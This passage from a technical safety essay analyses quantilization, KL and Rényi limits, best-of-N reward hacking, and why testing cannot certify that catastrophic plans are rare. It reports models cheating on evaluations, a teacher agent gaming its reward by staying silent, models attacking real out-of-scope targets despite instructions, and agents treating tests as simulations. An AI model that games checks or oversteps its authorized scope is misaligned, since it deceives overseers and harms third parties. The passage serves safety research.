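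The directed search gave further evidence of light tails. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These measurements are old, cover only two small models, and concern the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues did not search every possible sequence, so they could not rule out rare texts with extreme rewards.

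They point out that earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that strong optimization against small reward models does reduce true quality. If the reward models' errors are light-tailed, they think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore only one way a KL penalty can fail.

### Stricter limits than KL divergence

Some later methods replace KL divergence with a measure that gives more weight to large probability ratios. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is:

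D = [1/(α − 1)] × ln Σ π(*x*)ᵅ γ(*x*)¹⁻ᵅ

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound on this divergence for best-of-*N*. At high orders the bound tends to ln *N* nats, which is the logarithm of the earlier limit of *N* on the probability ratio.

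The order greatly affects how much probability a policy can give the one-in-a-million plan. The table shows the maximum under a limit of 4.6 nats.

| Measure limited to 4.6 nats | Highest probability of the plan |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 1% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.025% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.01% |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 prevents the average score from growing without bound. The proof covers some heavy-tailed scores but not those with tails as heavy as the 1/*t*³ example. It also concerns only the score, so a policy within the limit can still carry out a harmful plan that scores well, although much less often at order 2 or higher.

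Stricter limits can also prevent useful selection. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably. Huang and colleagues use a penalty closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. Later researchers found that this method prevents quality from declining as *N* grows but is too conservative in practice. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-*N* that eliminates reward hacking in theory, but acknowledges that this variant may also be too conservative in practice.

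Another approach is to cap the score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this on ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token. With strong guidance and no cap, average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated as wins or ties fell below 40%. This decline did not occur when each token's reward was capped at 2. The result fits the exp(*R*/λ) limit, because a cap reduces the range *R*.

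Caps have a disadvantage when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits and losses are naturally heavy-tailed. If the developer caps them, the system has no reason to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

A developer can avoid extreme scores without choosing a cap by replacing each score with its rank between 0 and 1. The KL-penalized optimum at λ = 0.01 then makes no plan more than 100 times likelier, has an average rank of 99.0%, and has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, which almost exactly matches best-of-100. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a line of research that treats best-of-*N* as an approximation to the KL-penalized optimum. These figures show that the approximation is good when scores are ranks, but with raw scores, a single extreme value can make the two methods behave very differently.

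All of these limits measure distance from the base distribution. If the base is a model trained to predict human actions, its errors create further risks.

### Experiments on over-optimized scores

The best-of-*N* experiments measure how selection on a flawed score affects the quality of text. They usually define "true quality" as the rating of a second reward model or the correctness of an answer. None of them measures side effects in the world, such as a market crash or a damaged file. They are useful evidence about how selection favours outputs that the score overrates, but they do not show how often selection would favour a catastrophic plan.

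*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways true quality can change as a system draws more samples. Which one occurs depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the score among the lowest-scoring responses, and whether it rises or falls with the score among the highest-scoring ones.

| Regime | Quality among the lowest scores | Quality among the highest scores | Effect of more draws |
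|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Quality improves |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Quality improves, then declines |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Quality declines, then improves |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Quality declines |

Average quality can change direction more than once as *N* grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it changes at most once whatever the relationship between score and quality. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score and those in the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. Best-of-*N* returns a good response 40% of the time with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50, and 63% with 1,000, so average quality changes direction twice. The four regimes cover every case only if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

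In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small language model and rated them with a reward model, treating these ratings as true quality. To create a flawed score, they reversed the order of the top-rated 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of responses. As the number of draws increased to 1,000, true quality first rose and then collapsed.

*Soft best-of-N* picks among the *N* draws at random but favours higher scores. In one comparison, the soft version with its best setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-*N* from around 50 draws onwards, even when only the top 5% had flawed scores. The probability ratio in the soft version is also at most *N*, because the limit holds for any way of choosing among the draws.

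The second experiment used learned scores instead of deliberate errors. An established reward model provided the true ratings, and Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences. They used between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons for training and, in half of the cases, randomly chose 25% of the labels and made them wrong. They then used the small models to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

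Reward hacking was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. Some small models' scores matched the true ratings so poorly that any selection made responses worse. In the other cases, the developer could find the best number of draws by checking a sample of true ratings. Hidden harm is harder to manage this way because the developer has no true ratings for effects that nobody has measured.

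Another defence is to distrust high scores on unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward before choosing the best of *N* responses. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

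The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Peak" is the best result for any number of draws up to 512.

| Test | Reward only, peak | Reward only, 512 draws | Reward and penalty, peak | Reward and penalty, 512 draws | Penalty only, 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

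On all three tests, selecting by reward alone gave worse answers at 512 draws than at its peak. The penalty reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues describe their GSM8K results as improving steadily with more draws, although accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points from its peak. They also report a gain of 15.5% over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares their method's peak with the reward model's result at 512 draws. With both at 512 draws, their method was 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

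On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward and chose the most typical response. This suggests that the reward model was misleading at high *N*. Part of the benefit may have come from formatting. In one case study, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 responses, while the penalized score ranked it 996th. The answer was unusual because it did not follow the required format.

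The language models in both studies are much smaller than current systems, and most of the reward models are small too, so the number of draws at which quality peaked is a poor guide to setting *N* for a current system.

### Errors close to the base distribution

Limits on *N* and on KL divergence protect against harmful plans that are rare in the base distribution. Wahi illustrates how much this matters using an example with five possible outputs and two scores that make different mistakes. The values are exact, and the example involves no language model.

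| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e. Score B is nearly correct, but it ranks output a, the most common and the worst, above all the others. The table shows the average true quality of best-of-*N* with each score.

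| Draws | True quality, score A | True quality, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0 |

With score A, drawing eight samples more than doubles the average quality, because most sets of eight contain output c but neither d nor e. Quality falls only when the system draws enough samples to find the rare errors. With score B, even a second sample makes the result much worse, and quality is close to zero by the eighth.

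The KL-penalized optimum shows the same pattern. With score A, true quality rises to about 0.67 as λ decreases and then falls to 0.40 at λ = 0.05. With score B, it declines from the start.

A system that always chooses output a has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the base distribution, compared with 3.6 nats for best-of-100. Output a already has a probability of one half in the base distribution, so making it certain only doubles its probability. A KL limit strict enough to prevent this would also rule out almost all useful selection.

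## When the base distribution contains catastrophic plans

Quantilization, random satisficing and best-of-*N* sampling all limit how much more likely a plan can become than it was in the base distribution. That limit is not enough if catastrophic plans were already too common there. For a system that handles many tasks, even a share too small to detect with any realistic amount of testing can be too large.

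### How rare catastrophic plans have to be

By the 1/*q* bound, a quantilizer's chance of choosing a catastrophic plan on one task is at most the catastrophic share of the base distribution divided by *q*. Over *n* tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most *n* times that figure. A designer who will accept a total risk of *d* therefore needs:

catastrophic share ≤ *d* × *q*/*n*

Suppose the designer accepts a 1% risk over 10,000 independent tasks and sets *q* at 1%. The catastrophic share can then be at most 0.01 × 0.01/10,000, or one in a hundred million. A system that finishes one task a minute would complete 10,000 tasks in only a week.

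In the numerical example, 0.1% of the base distribution is harmful. If those plans were catastrophic, their share would be 100,000 times too high. A system that drew at random from the passing plans would choose a catastrophic plan 2.5% of the time, and would more likely than not cause a catastrophe within 28 tasks.

A larger *q* allows a larger share of catastrophic plans. At 10%, the limit rises to one in ten million, but the quantilizer in the example then fails at 80% of its tasks. The limit assumes the worst ranking, in which all the catastrophic plans fall in the top *q*. If catastrophe were unrelated to the score, a share of one in a million would be low enough, but a designer would need some evidence that they are unrelated before relying on that higher limit.

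The calculation treats each catastrophe as the result of a single plan. Harm that builds up across several choices needs a different analysis.

### Why testing cannot confirm the share

If the catastrophic share is *p*, the chance of drawing *m* plans without finding a catastrophic one is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖᵐ when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the share is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so *p* × *m* has to be at least ln 20, or about 3. After *m* samples without a failure, the failure rate is therefore probably below 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

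The table applies the rule with *d* and *q* both at 1%.

| Tasks | Largest acceptable share | Samples needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | One in a million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | One in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10 billion | 30 billion |

Someone also has to examine each sample for harm that the success check does not measure. At one minute per plan, 300 million plans would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. If the reviewers missed half of the catastrophic plans, they would need 600 million samples to reach the same conclusion. If they found one catastrophic plan, they would need about 470 million samples with no others among them.

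Testers can avoid much of this work by examining only the plans the quantilizer selects. The acceptable rate among those is *d*/*n*, or one in a million, so 3 million clean results would be enough. That is still 300 times as many runs as the deployment, and the result holds only for the score and mix of tasks used in the test. Catastrophic plans that ranked low under the old score could rank high under a new one.

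Automated review can cover large samples. After several of its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the AI developer Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the four incidents already known and nothing else of similar severity. But 9.2 million is only about 3% of 300 million, and an automated reviewer may miss the same kinds of harm as the model under review.

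Most tests are far smaller. OpenAI compared two of its models in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if a model had completed them all without failure, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below one in 18,000.

Testing is much better at ruling a base distribution out than at showing it is safe. If one plan in a thousand is catastrophic, 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one. When testing finds nothing, the designer needs another reason to think catastrophic plans are rare enough, and it has to come from how the base distribution was made.

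### Base distributions without people

The simplest base distribution is uniform, which gives every possible plan the same probability. Most random strings do nothing when run as programs, so the catastrophic share may be tiny, but the pass rate is tiny too. If a task requires 100 particular bits to be right, about one random plan in 10³⁰ passes. A quantilizer with *q* near 10⁻³⁰ has no useful guarantee, and one with *q* = 1% will almost never complete the task.

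A simplicity-weighted distribution gives shorter programs more probability, usually by halving the probability for each extra bit of length. An ordinary competent plan can be long because it contains many details about how people do the job, while a program that searches for whatever raises the score can be short. If the ordinary plan takes 1,000 bits and the search program takes 300, the search program is 2⁷⁰⁰ times as likely, and it may well find the harmful plans that the designer wanted to avoid.

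The main reason to expect harm to be rare is that somebody has already been doing the task without causing a disaster, and that reason doesn't apply to either distribution.

### Human demonstrations

People cause disasters, by mistake and sometimes on purpose, so human demonstrations probably contain some catastrophic plans. The designer can choose careful demonstrators, but a data set is usually too small to show how careful they are. Carey's largest set had 3,835 demonstrations. If none of them was catastrophic, the rule of three would put the demonstrators' rate of catastrophic plans below about one in 1,300.

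The historical record can provide much better evidence for established professions. Someone who completes ten tasks on each of 250 working days a year completes 100,000 in a 40-year career, so 3,000 such careers without a catastrophe would supply the 300 million clean samples. This is probably the strongest evidence available for any base distribution, but it covers only harm that somebody noticed and traced to its source, and only work that people have done many times.

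Demonstrations also have to vary. If a person would do the same thing in a given situation 99.5% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% has few alternatives to choose from. Plans in the remaining 0.5% that score higher than the usual one can make up as much as half of its choices, and they may be clever variations or mistakes. Designers can get more variety by drawing on many people or by presenting the same problem in slightly different ways.

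### Ordinary actions with large consequences

Taylor raised a more basic doubt about human demonstrations. Most ordinary actions may be either very good or very bad because of long chains of consequences, as in the *butterfly effect*, where a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather. A phone call that delays someone by a minute can prevent a fatal accident or cause one. Although each effect is enormous, the good and bad ones may cancel on average, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless.

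Suppose one plan in a million eventually causes a catastrophe and another one in a million prevents an equally large one. These effects average to zero, but the share of catastrophic plans is still 100 times the acceptable level in the earlier calculation. If all the plans that cause catastrophes rank in the top 1% and none of the plans that prevent them do, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 choices and prevents none, so the good effects no longer offset the bad ones.

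This requires a connection between the score and the distant consequences. If nobody can predict whether the phone call prevents an accident or causes one, neither kind of plan is likely to score higher, and the effects still cancel after selection. That seems a reasonable assumption for current systems on narrow tasks.

The objection is harder to answer for a system that can predict the consequences. Taylor worried that a superintelligence could work out which ordinary actions would end well. Actions whose distant effects it could exploit might then score higher, and the cancellation would no longer hold. She left open whether this would happen and how large the problem would be in practice.

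The objection also affects what the designer counts as a catastrophe. If the definition includes every remote consequence, the share of catastrophic plans might exceed one in a hundred million even in the safest profession. Counting only foreseeable consequences lowers this share, but the guarantee then covers only those consequences.

### A model that predicts people

Collecting hundreds of plans from real people for every task would be slow and expensive, so a designer would normally train a model to predict what people do. The base distribution then contains the model's errors as well as any catastrophic plans people would choose. Suppose the demonstrators never choose a catastrophic plan, but 1% of the model's erroneous plans are catastrophic. To keep the catastrophic share at one in a hundred million, no more than one in a million of the model's plans could be erroneous.

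Training doesn't push errors that low. It penalizes a predictor for giving too little probability to what people did, but barely penalizes it for giving a small amount of probability to things they never do. If a predictor puts one part in 10,000 of its probability on catastrophic plans, its average loss rises by only about 0.0001 nats per plan. That is hard to detect in training, yet the catastrophic share is 10,000 times too high.

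Cohen and colleagues show why this undermines a KL limit. Suppose a trusted engineer never disables a certain alarm, a predictor gives that action a probability of one in 10,000, and an agent disables the alarm with that same probability. The agent's KL divergence from the predictor is zero, and the engineer's divergence from the predictor is tiny. The agent's divergence from the engineer is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the engineer never does.

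Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that uses *Solomonoff induction*. The predictor assigns a prior weight to every computable hypothesis about what will happen next, including how trusted demonstrators will act, with higher weights for hypotheses that have shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrators. An agent then maximizes a utility function subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the predictor.

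Let *E* be an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a moment when the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. They prove that once *E* happens, some policy achieves any chosen level of expected utility below the maximum while staying close to the predictor. Its KL divergence is limited by a quantity Δ, measured in bits, which adds up four lengths:

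- the shortest program for the utility function
- the shortest program that recognizes *E*
- the shortest program for a number that combines the chosen utility level with the predictor's probability for the history so far
- a small constant for the code that searches through policies.

The proof builds a rival to each of the predictor's hypotheses:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until *E* happens, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrator will follow the high-utility policy.
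2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2⁻ᐃ times that of the original.
3. Since *E* has never happened, both hypotheses have made identical predictions. No evidence so far can have favoured one over the other.
4. The predictor therefore still gives the high-utility policy a share of roughly 2⁻ᐃ or more, and an agent can switch to that policy for a KL cost of about Δ bits.

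The argument does not depend on how the trusted people would really behave. Even if they would certainly never act that way after *E*, the predictor has no data on them in that situation and cannot rule it out. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal. A utility function that adds up rewards has a very short program, so it contributes little to Δ.

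More demonstrations hardly help, because the limit does not depend on how many trusted actions the predictor has observed. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the way developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

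How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of Δ. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits (693 nats), about the length of a 125-character program. An agent with an average allowance of 0.01 nats per token accumulates that much in about 70,000 tokens. If the limit applies to the total, the agent could use all 693 nats at one moment.

A quantilizer that chooses one whole policy with *q* = 1% fares better, because it can make a policy at most 100 times likelier, or 6.6 bits. The proof guarantees only that the dangerous policy's share is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A share that small would be harmless even after selection, but the actual share could be larger. A probability of one in a hundred million corresponds to only 26.6 bits. If a catastrophic policy needs fewer extra bits than that, an ideal predictor already gives it too much probability, and limiting the probability ratio does not solve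 the problem.

Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from one set of plans to another, and found it worse than KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize utility, even when the base distribution perfectly imitates the trusted person. A KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability in the base distribution.

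### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the base distribution, and the researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from it to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

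With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy but could not keep it up as reliably.

The agent used most of its KL allowance on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a run of empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the run added almost no KL divergence. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 20-nat agent was silent in a larger share of its replies. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

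They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, compare transcripts. It chose the unmodified model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student worried about bothering them. The agent therefore probably moved much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

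The researchers trained only three agents with the larger limit and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of those four because it had not learned to earn much reward. A silent teacher is also far from a catastrophe. The result supports the claim that agents can exploit a predictor's tendency to continue simple patterns. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are simple in general. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic as a machine learning method, so the theorem is a warning about what better predictors might do.

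### A predictor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* predictor. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

Suppose two hypotheses remain about how an engineer would respond to a fault:

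| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Unusual repair | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| Disable the alarm | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 11% |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the two hypotheses and assign some probability to disabling the alarm. The pessimistic predictor assigns zero probability, because under one plausible hypothesis the engineer would never disable the alarm.

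If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the predictor is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. If a quantilizer treated asking for help as one of its plans, the same inequality would limit its probability for any other plan to 1/*q* times the demonstrator's, so the designer would no longer have to worry about the predictor's errors.

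Asking for help should become rarer with experience. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the total is finite. The probability of asking can therefore exceed 10% at only a finite number of steps, though the proof does not show that this number is small.

Nobody knows how to build the predictor efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar data could all make the same mistake, and taking the lowest of their probabilities would not correct it. The method also preserves any catastrophic plans the demonstrators would choose, and staying close to human behaviour may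 limit how far the system can surpass it.

### Models already trained to pass checks

Many developers would use a current language model as the base distribution because it can complete difficult tasks. Such a model has usually been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with success checks. That training already selects for behavior that passes the checks, and *q* does not measure this earlier selection.

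In the numerical example, suppose training raises the pass rate from 2% to 100% by making every passing plan 50 times as likely. The share of plans that are harmful and pass rises from 0.05% to 2.5%. A developer then treats the trained model as the base and applies a quantilizer with *q* = 10%. If the harmful plans have the highest scores, the quantilizer chooses one 25% of the time. The quantilizer still guarantees that no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trained model, but harmful passing plans are now 500 times as likely as before training. Training and the quantilizer together apply about 9 bits of selection, of which the quantilizer contributes 3.3.

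Using the model from before this training would not automatically be safer. Because its pass rate is only 2%, the developer would have to select more strongly to get a useful system, and random satisficing would produce the same 50-fold increase that training did. Training can also reduce harm if it penalizes harmful plans directly. OpenAI attributes the better behaviour of its GPT-6 Astra model to changes ranging from its pre-training data to its grading during reinforcement learning. The developer needs an estimate of the harmful share in the final model, which a quantilizer's settings do not provide.

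Trained models do cheat on success checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one case, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and AISI found that it had run code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. When no harmless plan can pass, every plan that passes is a form of cheating, however rare such plans are in the base distribution.

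### Rates of unauthorized actions in tests

AISI also counted more serious behaviour in its August 2026 *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a July cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Of the 19 such actions AISI identified, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

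In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rates of completed attacks at 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

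None of these actions was a catastrophe in the sense used here. They still matter when choosing a base distribution, because they occurred without a quantilizer or any other added selection. A developer who drew plans from these models under the same conditions would start with a base distribution in which several percent of plans are harmful.

The rates of harm in AISI's tests do not apply to ordinary use. A deployment rate is an average over all the situations a system encounters, weighted by how often each occurs. AISI estimated the rate of harm in a few situations that it chose because they were difficult and revealing, and did not measure how often such situations arise.

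Several features of the July exercise probably raised the rate. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and the instructions did not specifically forbid the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the intended task, though AISI notes that some agents did so even with correct instructions. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A statistical interval that treats the 122 runs as independent trials would therefore be too narrow.

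Other features could bias a test in either direction. An agent that suspects a simulation may behave unusually well because it expects an evaluation, or unusually badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measure whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real use. AISI named evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its September results.

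In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions that it may be in a simulation.

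The starting point of a test matters when interpreting its results. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In its sabotage research, AISI considers tests that continue an earlier harmful transcript less direct evidence than tests that start from scratch.

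Different tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI found more unauthorized attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations.

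The rates still matter despite these uncertainties. Suppose a situation like the July exercise led to a catastrophe 8% of the time. If the system faced such a situation in one task in eight million, those tasks alone would use up the whole allowance of one catastrophe in a hundred million tasks.

### Improving the base distribution

The most direct fix is to filter the base distribution by rejecting plans that a detector flags as harmful. In the numerical example, suppose the detector catches 99% of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects half of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 plans, one harmful and 49,950 harmless plans remain, so the harmful share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 50,000. Reducing that share to one in 100 million without rejecting any harmless plans would require a detector that misses only one harmful plan in 100,000.

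Five detectors that each miss 10% of harmful plans would together miss only 1 in 100,000 if their errors were independent. Their errors will rarely be independent, because a harmful plan that looks ordinary enough to pass one detector will probably pass the others. Filtering also makes every surviving plan more likely. If the surviving plans made up half of the original probability, a catastrophic plan among them becomes twice as likely, and a quantilizer can then raise its probability by up to another factor of 1/*q*.

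Developers can instead filter the training data so that a model never learns to produce certain plans. AISI tested filtering on open protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable under further training. That is a concern for any base model that later goes through reinforcement learning, which may restore what the filter removed.

A second repair multiplies each plan's probability by exp(−β × impact) and rescales the results. Impact could measure how much the plan changes the system's ability to achieve other goals, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Unlike a filter, this does not require a sharp line between harmful and harmless plans. To make catastrophic plans 100,000 times rarer, β × impact has to be about 11.5 higher for them than for typical plans.

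Useful plans often have some impact too. If the penalty makes harmless passing plans ten times rarer, the pass rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the system has to select ten times harder to find one. The net improvement among passing plans is 10,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold, which would still be large but depends on the measure of impact. The grid agent's loosened thresholds change very little until the day of the blackout, so a penalty might leave that plan almost as likely as before.

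General improvements in training have reduced misbehaviour by much less than the example requires. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Going from one harmful plan in 1,000 to one in a hundred million would require halving the rate about 17 times.

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by having experts examine each demonstration and remove any that could cause serious harm. If the designer then trains a predictor on the remaining demonstrations, its errors introduce plans that nobody screened, so the designer also needs something like the pessimistic predictor to preserve the benefit of screening.

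The designer can also use the screened plans themselves as the base distribution, with no predictor. Suppose experts have approved 10,000 complete plans. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks one of the 100 highest-scoring plans. The experts can check every plan it could choose, so they need 10,000 careful reviews instead of 300 million samples. But they must catch every catastrophic plan, because even one among the 10,000 would make the catastrophic share 10,000 times too high.

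A fixed collection suits repetitive work, such as standard repairs to a well-understood machine. It is much less useful for new problems, where the approved plans might all fail the success check. Reviewers also approve a plan for particular circumstances. A valve setting that is safe on one pipeline may burst another, so the designer has to check that each new task resembles the one for which the reviewers approved the plan.

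## Long tasks and plans that create stronger optimizers

A quantilizer's guarantee covers one choice of a complete plan. An agent that works for several hours makes thousands of smaller choices, and its designer can quantilize each choice or the whole sequence. Quantilizing each choice is easier to implement, but it protects much less against harm that depends on how the choices combine.

### Why small limits multiply

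Taylor illustrated the difference with two games. In each, the system picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. Under the base distribution, both numbers are uniformly random, and *q* is 12.5%.

A system that quantilizes each game separately names a number of at least 0.875 both times. Only one in 64 possible pairs meets this condition. A system that quantilizes the pair keeps the top eighth of all pairs by total score, which are those that total at least 1.5. The table assumes that all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875.

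| Method | Chance of a costly pair | Hidden cost relative to the base | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.6% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quantilize the pair | 12.5% | 8 | 1.67 |
| Quantilize each game | 100% | 64 | 1.88 |

Quantilizing each game separately scores higher only because it selects more strongly. Quantilizing the pair with *q* = 1/64 would have the same limit of 64 and a slightly higher average score (1.882 instead of 1.875), as the optimality result for single choices implies.

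The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the probability of each step can increase by a factor of at most 1/*q*, the probability of a sequence of *T* steps can increase by a factor of up to (1/*q*)ᵀ.

| Steps | Limit if each step keeps the top half | Share each step must keep for a total limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63% |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 95.5% |
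| 1,000 | About 10³⁰¹ | 99.54% |

In the numerical example, 0.1% of whole plans are harmful. If the system keeps the top half of its options at each step, the upper bound on the probability of harm doubles with each step. After ten steps, the bound is 1,024 times 0.1%, which is more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of harm.

This is a worst case, which requires the harmful sequence to rank near the top at every step. That can happen easily when the score rewards each step towards the harm. In the earlier example of 20 yes-or-no decisions, the score rose by one point for each decision that matched the catastrophic plan. If the system quantilizes each decision at 50%, it always takes the higher-scoring of two equally likely options, so it reaches the catastrophic plan every time. If it quantilized complete plans at 50% instead, it would choose that plan about twice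 in a million attempts.

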